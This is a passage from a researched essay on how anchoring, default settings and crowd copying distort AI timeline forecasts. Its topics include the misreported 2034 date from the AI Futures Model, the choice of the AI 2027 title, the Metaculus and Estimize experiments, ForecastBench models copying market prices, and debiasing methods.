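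In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the model's structure, which treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in almost everything as one more research milestone, so faster AI research brings both dates forward. People with longer timelines often dispute this step because they expect bottlenecks outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. METR's report is about AI research, so it can't settle this dispute. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI may account for less of it.

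### The date on the screen and the visitor

None of these comparisons randomly assigned different presets to visitors, so they measure the effect of presets on a model's date but not on visitors' beliefs. The 29-year gap between the dates produced by Epoch AI's presets and by the superforecasters' inputs could have a large effect on visitors who treat the date as expert advice, and none on those who only want to try the sliders.

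Experimenters could show half their visitors the Direct Approach with Epoch AI's presets and the other half the same model with the superforecasters' inputs, described in the same way. They would record which inputs people changed, then ask for their own forecasts on a page without the model. If visitors replaced every preset with what they believed, the model would give the two groups similar dates, apart from chance differences. If they changed only one or two inputs, the model's dates would stay far apart, and the difference between the groups' own forecasts would show how much of that gap the visitors had accepted.

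## Do published dates change what readers expect?

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had postponed his forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The date came from the inputs of his colleague Eli Lifland. When the AI Futures Model went online the month before, its front page showed results for Lifland's parameters because he was the model's first author, and a note beside the graphs named him.

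Later that January, the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists four newspapers that implied the displayed date was Kokotajlo's view: The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The group also changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. Lifland said on AXRP that opening the page with Kokotajlo's numbers is less likely to confuse readers because Kokotajlo is the more prominent of the two.

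### Is the correction fair?

The charge is only partly right for one of the four newspapers, The Independent. *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* attributes 2034 to the group's new modelling and separately quotes Kokotajlo's own forecast of "around 2030". But it never mentions Lifland, and it presents Kokotajlo's words as an explanation of the December update, although he wrote them in November, before the model came out.

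The business magazine Inc. made the mistake much more plainly in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which attributes a forecast of superintelligence in 2034 to Kokotajlo himself. Oddly, the correction criticizes Inc. for a different error but omits the magazine from the list for this one. The trade site TechCentral.ie gave 2034 as the revised prediction of "Kokotajlo and his colleagues".

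The date wasn't Lifland's forecast either. In January 2026, his median for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was January 2035. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at all of those tasks, would come later still. The model produced the 2034 date when every input was set to Lifland's median for that input. The AI Futures Project warns that this result can differ a lot from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

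Suppose superintelligence needs two breakthroughs, and each has an even chance of arriving by 2034. A model that uses the median date for each breakthrough gives 2034 for superintelligence. But if the breakthroughs are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both will have arrived by then, so the median date for superintelligence must be later.

This is good evidence that a default display can change what the press says a person believes, since the wrong attributions match the page's opening settings and contradict Kokotajlo's public statements. Some outlets may have copied others, so the number of outlets adds less evidence than it seems to. The reports also can't show whether any readers came to expect superintelligence in 2034.

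Changing the default fixed the attribution to Kokotajlo but may have caused another confusion. His AGI median in January 2026 was December 2030, about four years before Lifland's, so the new default probably moved the first dates on the page several years earlier, though nobody's forecast had changed. A visitor who takes the opening date as the whole group's view will still be wrong, but the date will now be too early instead of too late.

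### Why the title said 2027

When work began on the first draft of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, as it had been since late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's median was 2031 by then. *AI 2027* nevertheless kept the original year.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained why it kept the 2027 date on the day it came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", he wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing it would be annoying. Lifland has confirmed that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the authors saw roughly a one-in-five chance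 of events moving at least that quickly.

The group's method of writing the scenario also favoured an early date. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives only its author's views, compares the method to planning a building project by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Each step may be reasonable, but the plan leaves out surprises. Surprises such as a war over Taiwan can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up.

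Lifland described a similar problem on AXRP. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include one. But over the 30 months from the scenario's start in mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). A story with no such events can be more likely than any other single story and still probably be wrong. Lifland thinks the group should perhaps have included more such events.

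### Does the title mislead?

Critics object that people naturally take a year in a title to be the forecast. If the authors' medians ran from 2028 into the early 2030s, they could have set the story in 2029 or 2030. And if 2027 passes without the events in the story, people may dismiss the warning as well as the date.

One author replied that a scenario can reasonably use the most likely year, as long as that year isn't at the extremes of the forecast and the writers are open about the choice. He also thought it somewhat important to warn people that AI could transform the world very soon. Lifland told AXRP that the title made people focus on timelines more than the group had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. But he thinks many readers changed their minds in the right direction, towards "it could happen quickly".

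The defence depends on how open the authors were, and their record is mixed. Alexander's launch post was very clear, but the explanation was much easier to miss on the scenario's own page. Within a week of publication, MIRI noted in an essay that it was tucked away in places like a footnote, and predicted that people would later look back on the scenario as too fast. On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a plain statement to the foreword that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

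Kokotajlo has also had second thoughts about the title, which the group chose after surveying its members. His favourite was *What 2027 Looks Like*, which would have had the same problem. He now thinks the only better option was his third choice, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*.

### How a forecast can seem to move seven years

The title caused more trouble when the forecasts changed. Most newspapers took the old forecast to be 2027, which was the most likely year, and compared it with a new median or model result. Here are four ways to describe how Kokotajlo's views changed between April 2025 and early 2026. The calculations treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does in its graph.

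| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year for AGI, both times | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median for AGI, both times | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Old most likely year, new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence in the scenario, then in the model with Lifland's inputs | Late 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |

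The first two rows compare dates of the same kind, and they show a real change of mind. The third row adds a year by switching to a different kind of date. The fourth also switches to a different person, and from a story to a model's output.

If a journalist hears a forecaster's most likely year in one interview and their median year in the next, the forecast can seem to have changed when it hasn't.

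The Independent correctly described 2027 as the group's most likely year, then set it beside the new dates in the 2030s. Its article also mentions a delay of about three years, which is too short to move a forecast from 2027 to 2034. An attentive reader could have noticed that the dates were of different kinds, but could not have worked out which kinds.

The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame. In its correction, it calls the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. Journalists would have had to search for those numbers to compare the same statistic from both forecasts.

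Other accounts treated a modest change in probability as if it settled the question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticized the scenario from the start, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027". Kokotajlo still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Marcus was more accurate when he wrote that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade, since a median of 2030 puts the chance of arrival before then slightly below half. But the same median makes arrival soon afterwards quite likely, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

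Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry about being misled. If so, the confusion over what 2027 meant reached people who make AI policy.

### Telling people when AI will take their jobs

News coverage can show how a date spreads, but only an experiment can show whether it changes what people expect. The closest one is a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, published in *The Journal of Politics* and summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year when transformative AI would cause job losses.

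The texts described experts predicting that machines could replace people in jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

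People who read about an earlier year were generally no more worried than those who read about a later one, and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The date also hardly changed when they expected automation to arrive. The university's account describes a slight shift towards earlier dates in one place and no meaningful shift in another, without giving a number of years.

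Together, the three texts made people more worried about unemployment than the control group, but didn't change their policy views. Only the 2060 text had a statistically significant effect on worry about job loss by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026 or 2030. Another possible explanation is that all three texts raised worry by a similar small amount, and only one effect reached significance by chance. Showing that the 2060 text worries people more than the 2026 text would require comparing those two groups directly and finding a significant difference.

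Unlike the control condition, the texts both gave a date and described experts predicting widespread job losses. So the rise in worry may come from hearing that experts expect job losses at all, rather than from the date. Only the comparison between 2026, 2030 and 2060 isolates the effect of the year.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the date. It would almost certainly have detected an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, the average in anchoring research.

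### Why is this effect smaller than anchoring?

The dates in the texts were up to 34 years apart. If they had shifted estimates as strongly as the anchors did in the study of Iowa doctors, where the index was 0.34, the 2060 group would have expected automation almost 12 years later than the 2026 group. Menon and Zhang describe expectations as "remarkably stable", so the difference they found was probably much smaller.

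Several things could explain the difference. Menon and Zhang's participants only read the date and didn't have to say whether their own answer was earlier or later. They also estimated something different, the automation of particular jobs rather than the arrival of transformative AI. Both of these tend to weaken anchoring. People also know a lot about their own jobs and may have reasoned from that.

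The year 2026 may also have been too extreme to affect respondents' answers, since the survey took place in March 2024. In the Israeli recession experiments, anchors well below what people already believed had almost no effect on their estimates. Similarly, someone who thinks their job is safe for decades might respond to 2026 much as they would to 2030.

These results suggest that seeing an expert date once has little effect on public attitudes to automation. They are less informative about people who follow AI closely, or about dates that appear in a long and vivid story. *AI 2027* presents its year through month-by-month events, and many of its readers chose to read it. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or a version with a different year.

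### Does the tone matter more than the date?

The story around a date may influence people more than the date does. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political messages about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician, or no statement. The experiment did not vary when AI would arrive.

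In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects are modest but clearer than anything Menon and Zhang found for policy. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Battiston and colleagues had more than four times as many participants and used statements that argued for particular policies.

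About 45% of the control group was willing to sign a petition on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered that share by about 3 points, even though the balanced statement made people more likely to call for intervention. Only around 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition. Similarly, seeing an alarming date might make readers answer a survey more anxiously without changing what they do.

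### What opinion trends can't settle

Without an experiment on *AI 2027*, it is hard to tell whether the scenario changed people's expectations. A comparison of public opinion before and after its release in April 2025 would also reflect other influences. People were trying new AI models, hearing company leaders predict AGI within a few years and reading about automation at work, any of which could have made them expect AI sooner. Surveying only the scenario's readers wouldn't help much, since people who already expected AI soon were probably more likely to read it.

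Evidence that opinion didn't change has the same problem. A year after *AI 2027* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median date for AI to do eight-hour software tasks was still seven years later than the experts'. The scenario may still have had an effect, because the gap might have been wider without it.

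## Do forecasters learn from the crowd's forecast or copy it?

People who forecast AGI on a prediction platform usually see the crowd's date each time they open the question, close to where they enter their own. In 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "general AI" system was 8 November 2030, with about 1,900 people contributing. Their agreement is stronger evidence if more of them worked out a date for themselves.

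### What the platforms show

Metaculus puts the crowd forecast in its list of questions, so users can see it before they open a question. For general AI, the list showed the median and the middle half of the crowd's probability distribution, which ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, the median was September 2027.

In early 2025, a table on the Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) listed 2026, 2030 and 2038 as the "community" forecast's 25%, 50% and 75% points, next to a blank "My Prediction" column. The crowd's dates could have anchored forecasters, but they weren't a default because the page didn't fill them in as the forecaster's own prediction.

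According to Metaculus, users forecast a date by dragging a slider that changes the shape of a bell curve. They can also add more curves and give each one a weight. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive either by 2032 or not for a century needs at least two curves. If they use only one, the forecast they report will be smoother than the one they believe.

Whoever writes a question chooses its range of dates. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a range that almost certainly contains the answer, "but no wider", so forecasters could reasonably take the range as a hint. On the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the range runs from March 2020 to 2200, and forecasters can also put some probability on dates before or after it. The middle of that range is 2110, but the crowd's median in 2025 was May 2027. Unlike the Germans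 who estimated their television viewing, these forecasters evidently did not treat the middle as typical.

Metaculus hides the crowd forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't bias the later ones. Both AGI questions opened in 2020, so their crowd forecasts have been visible for years. Some tournaments hide the crowd forecast for longer, which *Metaculus launches Quarterly Cup Tournament* describes as a way to identify exceptional forecasters. One of Metaculus's scores compares each forecaster with a fixed baseline, so once the crowd forecast is visible, a person who copies an accurate one will score well without knowing anything about the subject.

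Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market called *When will the first general AI system be devised* that uses the same criteria as the Metaculus question on general AI. In 2025, the market showed a single "expected" year of 2036, while Metaculus's median was 2030. The two may be consistent, because an expected year is a mean, which is usually later than the median. The market also had only 23 traders.

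On other Manifold markets, traders bet on whether AGI will arrive by a deadline. One of these, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, stood at 5% at one point in 2025. Traders may also see another platform's forecast. The description of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes a Metaculus median date of 18 October 2025, which implies a chance of more than 50% by the end of that year. The market's price was later 29%, so its traders had not simply copied Metaculus. One of them bet against weak AGI because the Metaculus criteria looked too demanding, but this market depended instead on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived.

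Real-money markets such as Polymarket can't hide the crowd forecast, because it is the price traders pay. These markets often offer a separate contract for each deadline or period. When the periods are separate bins, the way they are divided can also affect prices, an effect called partition dependence.

Copying affects prediction markets and Metaculus differently. A trader who accepts the market price has no reason to trade, so the price stays the same. A Metaculus user who accepts the crowd's date can enter it as their own forecast, and the site counts one more forecaster. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight in its median, so a copy can make an old opinion count as a new one.

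### When is it right to move?

Suppose a forecaster privately expects general AI in 2045, sees the crowd's date of 2030 and enters 2036. Researchers who study advice measure how far she moved with this formula:

weight on advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

Her weight is (2036 − 2045) ÷ (2030 − 2045), or 0.6. It would be 0 if she had ignored the crowd and 1 if she had adopted its date.

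Whether 0.6 is too much depends on how accurate she and the crowd are. If neither tends to be early or late, and their errors are independent, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

*a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²),

where *a* is the typical size of her error and *b* is the typical size of the crowd's. If she is typically wrong by 12 years and the crowd by 6, the best weight is 144 ÷ 180, or 0.8, which gives 2033. By entering 2036, she moved too little.

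If she has read the same reports as the crowd, their errors will be correlated, and her own estimate adds even less. In this example, the best weight on the crowd's forecast reaches 1 when the correlation is 0.5, so she would do best to copy it. Da and Huang (2019) note in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* that moving towards other people's forecasts can be completely rational.

Nobody knows how far off a crowd's AGI forecast typically is, though. Metaculus reports that its crowd is often more accurate than any individual, but that record comes from questions whose answers are already known. A platform can calculate a forecaster's weight on advice only if it recorded their forecast before showing them the crowd's. Otherwise, it can't distinguish someone who already expected AGI in 2030 from someone who copied that date from the crowd.

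### Separating learning from anchoring

People who are learning from a number should rely on it more when it is more informative, whereas people who are anchoring will move towards it even when it contains no information.

An experiment could test whether forecasters learn from the crowd's forecast or copy it by using two real forecasts from the 2023 ESPAI survey. One group of researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and another gave it a 50% chance by 2057. The experimenters would ask new participants for their own date in private, then show each of them 2040 or 2057 at random. They would also randomly vary the source of the number, which would be either a researcher who gave that date or a wheel that stopped on it.

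| Source of the number | Median answer after seeing 2040 | Median answer after seeing 2057 | Gap between answers ÷ 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 850 AI researchers | 2043 | 2053 | 0.59 |
| One AI researcher | 2046 | 2050 | 0.24 |
| A wheel of fortune | 2047 | 2049 | 0.12 |

The wheel's number carries no information about AI, so the 0.12 is pure anchoring. If anchoring is equally strong in each row, the remaining 0.47 in the top row comes from people treating the survey as evidence. They might still give that evidence too much or too little weight. To find out, the experimenters could repeat the test on questions that will soon have an answer and check whether people rely more on the crowds that turn out to be more accurate.

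No published experiment seems to have done this with AI dates, but the anchoring research described earlier suggests that both processes would appear.

### How copying passes for agreement

Copying the crowd's forecast can help a forecaster but mislead the forecast's readers. Suppose 100 people forecast when AGI will arrive, and each is typically wrong by 10 years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by 10 ÷ √100, or 1 year.

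Now suppose that only ten people think for themselves and the other 90 copy the average of those ten. The average of all 100 forecasts is then the average of the original ten, which is typically wrong by 10 ÷ √10, or about 3.2 years. But the 90 identical answers shrink the standard deviation of the forecasts from 10 years to about 3, so an analyst who assumes that all 100 are independent will calculate a typical error of 3 ÷ √100, or 0.3 years. If all 100 people had thought for themselves, the  actual and calculated errors would both have been about 1 year, so copying roughly triples the actual error while cutting the calculated one to about a third.

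Few people copy exactly, but partial copying also makes errors similar. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasters are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,900 people who forecast general AI on Metaculus would be worth five, and another thousand would hardly help. The actual correlation is unknown. It could be high even if nobody looked at the crowd forecast, because people who follow AI read much of the same news.

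### Better individuals, worse groups

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and had them answer each one five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. When they saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

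Simon Farrell objected in a letter, *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd* (2011), that the students' individual answers had improved. Both findings can be true, because of an identity that Da and Huang also use:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of individuals − diversity.

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each person's answer and the group's average. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average.

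The group's combined forecast can also become less accurate even as its members' individual forecasts become more accurate. Suppose three people forecast AGI one after another, and AGI arrives in 2041. The second person moves halfway from their private date to the first person's forecast. The third moves halfway from their private date to the average of the first two forecasts.

| | Forecasting alone | Seeing earlier forecasts |
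|---|---|---|
| First person | 2030 | 2030 |
| Second person | 2054 | 2042 |
| Third person | 2042 | 2039 |
| **Group average** | **2042** | **2037** |
| Average squared error of individuals | 97 | 42 |
| Diversity | 96 | 26 |
| Squared error of the group average | 1 | 16 |

After looking, two of the three people are either much closer to the truth or nearly as close as before, and the individuals' average squared error falls by more than half. But the group's average goes from one year late to four years early, because both of the others moved toward the first person's early date.

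If all three had instead given private forecasts, seen the average of 2042 and moved halfway towards it, the average would have stayed at 2042. The damage came from unequal influence rather than from convergence. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a similar difference in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). When everyone in a group had equal influence, the group's average tended to improve, because people with worse answers revised them more. When one person was at the centre of the group, the average tended to move towards that person's answer, which might be wrong.

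*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports a much larger online experiment than Lorenz's, with more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions. It found that seeing other people's answers harmed the group only in some cases.

### Hiding forecasts on a real platform

In 2015, Da and Huang ran an experiment on Estimize, a site where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. For randomly selected companies, they hid the crowd forecast and all individual forecasts from randomly selected users. These "blind" users could still see Wall Street's average forecast. The researchers matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything.

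Users who saw the crowd's forecast were individually more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, and their forecasts were about 11% less spread out. But the average forecast of users who hadn't seen it was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 reports.

Da and Huang give a *p*-value below 0.0001 for that last result, which seems too low. If each comparison were a coin flip, the blind average would win at least 62 times out of 103 about 2% of the time. The result is still reasonable evidence that hiding the forecasts helped.

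In a pilot covering 13 of the companies, blind users could revise their forecasts after the site showed them the other users' forecasts. Da and Huang estimate that users moved 53% of the way to the crowd forecast, which is a weight on advice of 0.53. Their estimate uses 104 forecasts, but users made 508 blind forecasts for these companies, so it probably leaves out most users who didn't revise. If the remaining forecasts didn't change, the average weight was only about 0.11.

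In the pilot, the average of the original blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the gain from using the blind forecasts was a hundredth of a cent per share. The ten gains add up to 3.2 cents, but so do the two losses, nearly all of which came from the drug company Gilead, so using the blind forecasts did not reduce the total error.

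The experiment still convinced Estimize, which wrote on its blog that it was "floored by the results," according to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds*. In November 2015, the company began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had entered their own. Its crowd beat the Wall Street average 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time afterwards. Other things may have changed over those years, but the comparison covers the same companies and the same quarters of the year.

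The improvement was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, where the share rose from 62% to 67%. Metaculus's AGI questions have far more forecasters than that, so hiding the crowd's date might help them less. But Estimize users learn within weeks how wrong they were, while people who forecast AGI may copy the same error for years before anything corrects it.

Da and Huang also found that users relied less on their own information when influential users had already forecast. By several measures, a user's influence was more closely related to how many forecasts they made and how many people viewed those forecasts than to their accuracy. This suggests that people were not just learning from the best forecasters. But the researchers did not randomize who forecast early, and in one passage they describe influential users as more accurate on average.

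### What AI systems do with a market price

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar comparison for AI systems. Half of its questions come from sites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, and it supplies the crowd's forecast from ten days before each forecast is due. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the test.

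Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied that the human forecasts were two years old. It also pointed out that one AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) then calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

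| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The displayed price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, an AI system | 76.6 |

The two rows for baseline models come from the same models answering the same questions, so the price caused the improvement. Scores rose in 29 of 30 runs. The models learned from the price, but on average they would have scored even better by copying it exactly.

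Dominus's main result is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown. This overstates the failure, because the test compared entries with the price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Even an exact copy of the displayed price would tend to score worse than the newer one. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because these systems have tools. A fairer comparison is with the score for copying the displayed price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored at or below that.

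The same detail makes the top scores more impressive. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the newer price. They had also seen the older price, and some used it openly, including one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." They evidently added information to that price, though 57 questions are few and the margin is barely significant. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, no entry clearly beat the newer price. Dominus still reports the superforecasters and Cassi separately, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

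A forecast that matches the market price is weak evidence of copying. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so two independent forecasters could easily both answer 1%. Dominus also notes that outside teams don't publish the instructions they give their systems, so we can't tell from a close match how a system arrived at its answer.

These prices also deserve more trust than a date for AGI, because they come from sites with long records and many of the questions were nearly settled. Dominus found that forecasters did better relative to the market when its price was near 50%. Questions about AGI in the 2030s are more like these uncertain questions, so an independent opinion may be more useful for them.

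### Deference among AI forecasters

People who publish AI timelines also influence one another outside the platforms. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, everyone after the first few people ignores their own information. Da and Huang point out that the group's forecast is then no more accurate than the one that started the cascade.

One forecaster tries to avoid contributing to such a cascade. In a discussion of Ord's essay on broad timelines, they gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They said they usually publish numbers close to what they believed before deferring to other experts. They can't completely separate their own view from other experts' views, because they formed it by talking to many people.

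Deferring makes this forecaster's median later, but it also raises their probability of very short timelines, so the curve becomes wider. Someone learning from experts who disagree should become less certain in this way, while someone who merely drifted towards the latest prominent date would have no reason to.

It can be hard to tell how many separate opinions a joint publication contains. One *AI 2027* co-author has explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that the others found 2027 plausible enough to help. Readers who saw several names under one date could easily have counted several independent forecasts of 2027, although the median forecast of Lifland, a co-author, was 2031.

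When Estimize began hiding forecasts, it told users that their own estimate might be less accurate than their peers' average but would still help build a better consensus. The same applies to AI timelines. Someone choosing a career should use the forecast they hold after listening to everyone else, but a researcher averaging experts' forecasts would learn more from the ones the experts held before listening to others, even if those are individually less accurate.

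## Which designs reduce these effects?

A platform can keep the crowd's forecast from anchoring users by hiding it, but a survey has to show its question, even if the wording acts as an anchor. Suppose a slider that starts on 2040 makes forecasts five years too early, and one that starts on 2060 makes them five years too late. Replacing both sliders with an empty box might remove the effect. Giving each slider to half the visitors and averaging their answers would cancel the errors, but only because they happen to be equal and opposite. Researchers who compared the two groups would find a ten-year gap but wouldn't know which date to believe.

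Most remedies come from research on other subjects. The only one researchers seem to have tested on AI timelines is randomly assigning respondents to different questions. This lets researchers measure format effects and average over them, but it does not remove them.

### Warnings and prizes

Telling people about anchoring is the easiest remedy, but it mostly fails. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported a test on 408 students who knew little about the number of doctors in their town. Students copied an ID number of about 1,930, said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that, and then estimated how many it listed. Before the comparison, three groups read a correct warning that having a large number in their heads would raise their answers. These groups' average estimates still ranged from 487 to 539, compared with 219 for students who never saw an ID number.

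Students in another group, who read the warning only after answering, lowered their average estimate from 745, but not by enough to undo the effect. People can learn from a warning which way they are likely to be wrong, but not by how much. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) cites these results as a reason to look for a remedy that doesn't require people to know the size of their bias.

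Warnings might work better when people supply their own starting number. For example, someone guessing vodka's freezing point may start from water's, knowing that the answer is lower. Epley and Gilovich (2005) reported in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* that warnings and payment both affected answers in such cases, but not when the experimenter supplied the number. Their test of warnings had only 48 participants.

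Later studies have not replicated the result for warnings. Smith and Norris (2019) repeated the test in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, using three samples with 599 people in total. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, reduced it in another and made no difference in the third. Warnings also didn't help in the replications by Röseler and colleagues described earlier, whether participants came up with the anchor themselves or were given it. Placing a note about anchoring above a timeline question would do little harm, but there is no good reason to expect it to help.

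The evidence is mixed on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may differ from the others in many ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested incentives experimentally and found that they made little or no difference. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis describes a meta-analysis that also found no discernible effect of financial incentives, across 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept for things.

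According to *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), motivation to be accurate reduces anchoring when people know which way to adjust. If forecasters see the year 2300 beside a question about full automation, a prize might encourage them to move further from that date, because they may be sure the answer is earlier. A prize may help less if they see 2040 and have no idea which way to move. Prizes like LEAP's may still make forecasters read the question more carefully.

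### Reasons against the number

Asking people why a number might be wrong has worked better than warning them about it. In Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's main experiment, a man took a ten-year-old Opel to garages and dealers and asked 60 experts whether a small dent was worth repairing. He told each expert that he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, a figure chosen at random. Each expert said whether the figure was too high or too low, then gave his own estimate. Before half of the experts gave their estimates, the man also told them that a friend had called the figure wrong, and asked them for reasons against it.

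| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 2,520 marks | 3,563 marks | 1,043 marks |
| Reasons against the figure | 2,783 marks | 3,130 marks | 347 marks |

Giving reasons cut the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates by two thirds, from 47% to 16% of the 2,200 marks between the anchors. But each of the four groups had only 15 people, and the reduction was barely statistically significant.

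Politeness could explain part of the result. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and the remark about the friend makes it easier to disagree. Mussweiler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 31 students and anchors they described as random. The students judged whether German chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next election was above or below an anchor of either 20% or 80%, and then estimated it. Between the two steps, some listed three reasons he would win, some listed three reasons he would lose, and the rest listed none. They also answered a similar question about an opposition leader.

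The reasons students listed moved estimates by almost a full standard deviation, more than the anchors did, but the anchors' effect was not significantly weaker in any group. Listing reasons apparently had a separate effect, which offset the anchor only when the two pushed estimates in opposite directions. Students who saw 80% and listed reasons for a defeat even gave lower estimates, on average, than students who saw 20% and listed reasons for a win. With about ten people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

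An AI survey that mentions 2040 and then asks why automation might take longer would probably produce later forecasts even if 2040 had not influenced anyone. Asking for one reason the milestone might come sooner and one reason it might come later should avoid pushing everyone in the same direction, although neither experiment tested that version.

Both the metastudy and Schley and Weingarten's review found weaker anchoring with debiasing treatments, which makes it more likely that some remedy of this kind works. Mussweiler and colleagues based theirs on selective accessibility, a theory of what causes anchoring that is now in some doubt. The remedy could work even if the theory is wrong, since thinking of another relevant fact may be enough to change someone's estimate.

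### Training

Training aims to change how people think about every later question. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave 238 people in Pittsburgh one training session on anchoring and two other biases. Some watched a 30-minute video. Others played a computer game for about an hour, in which they cleared their employer of a criminal charge and received feedback on how biased their decisions had been. Both the video and the game taught methods such as considering a different anchor.

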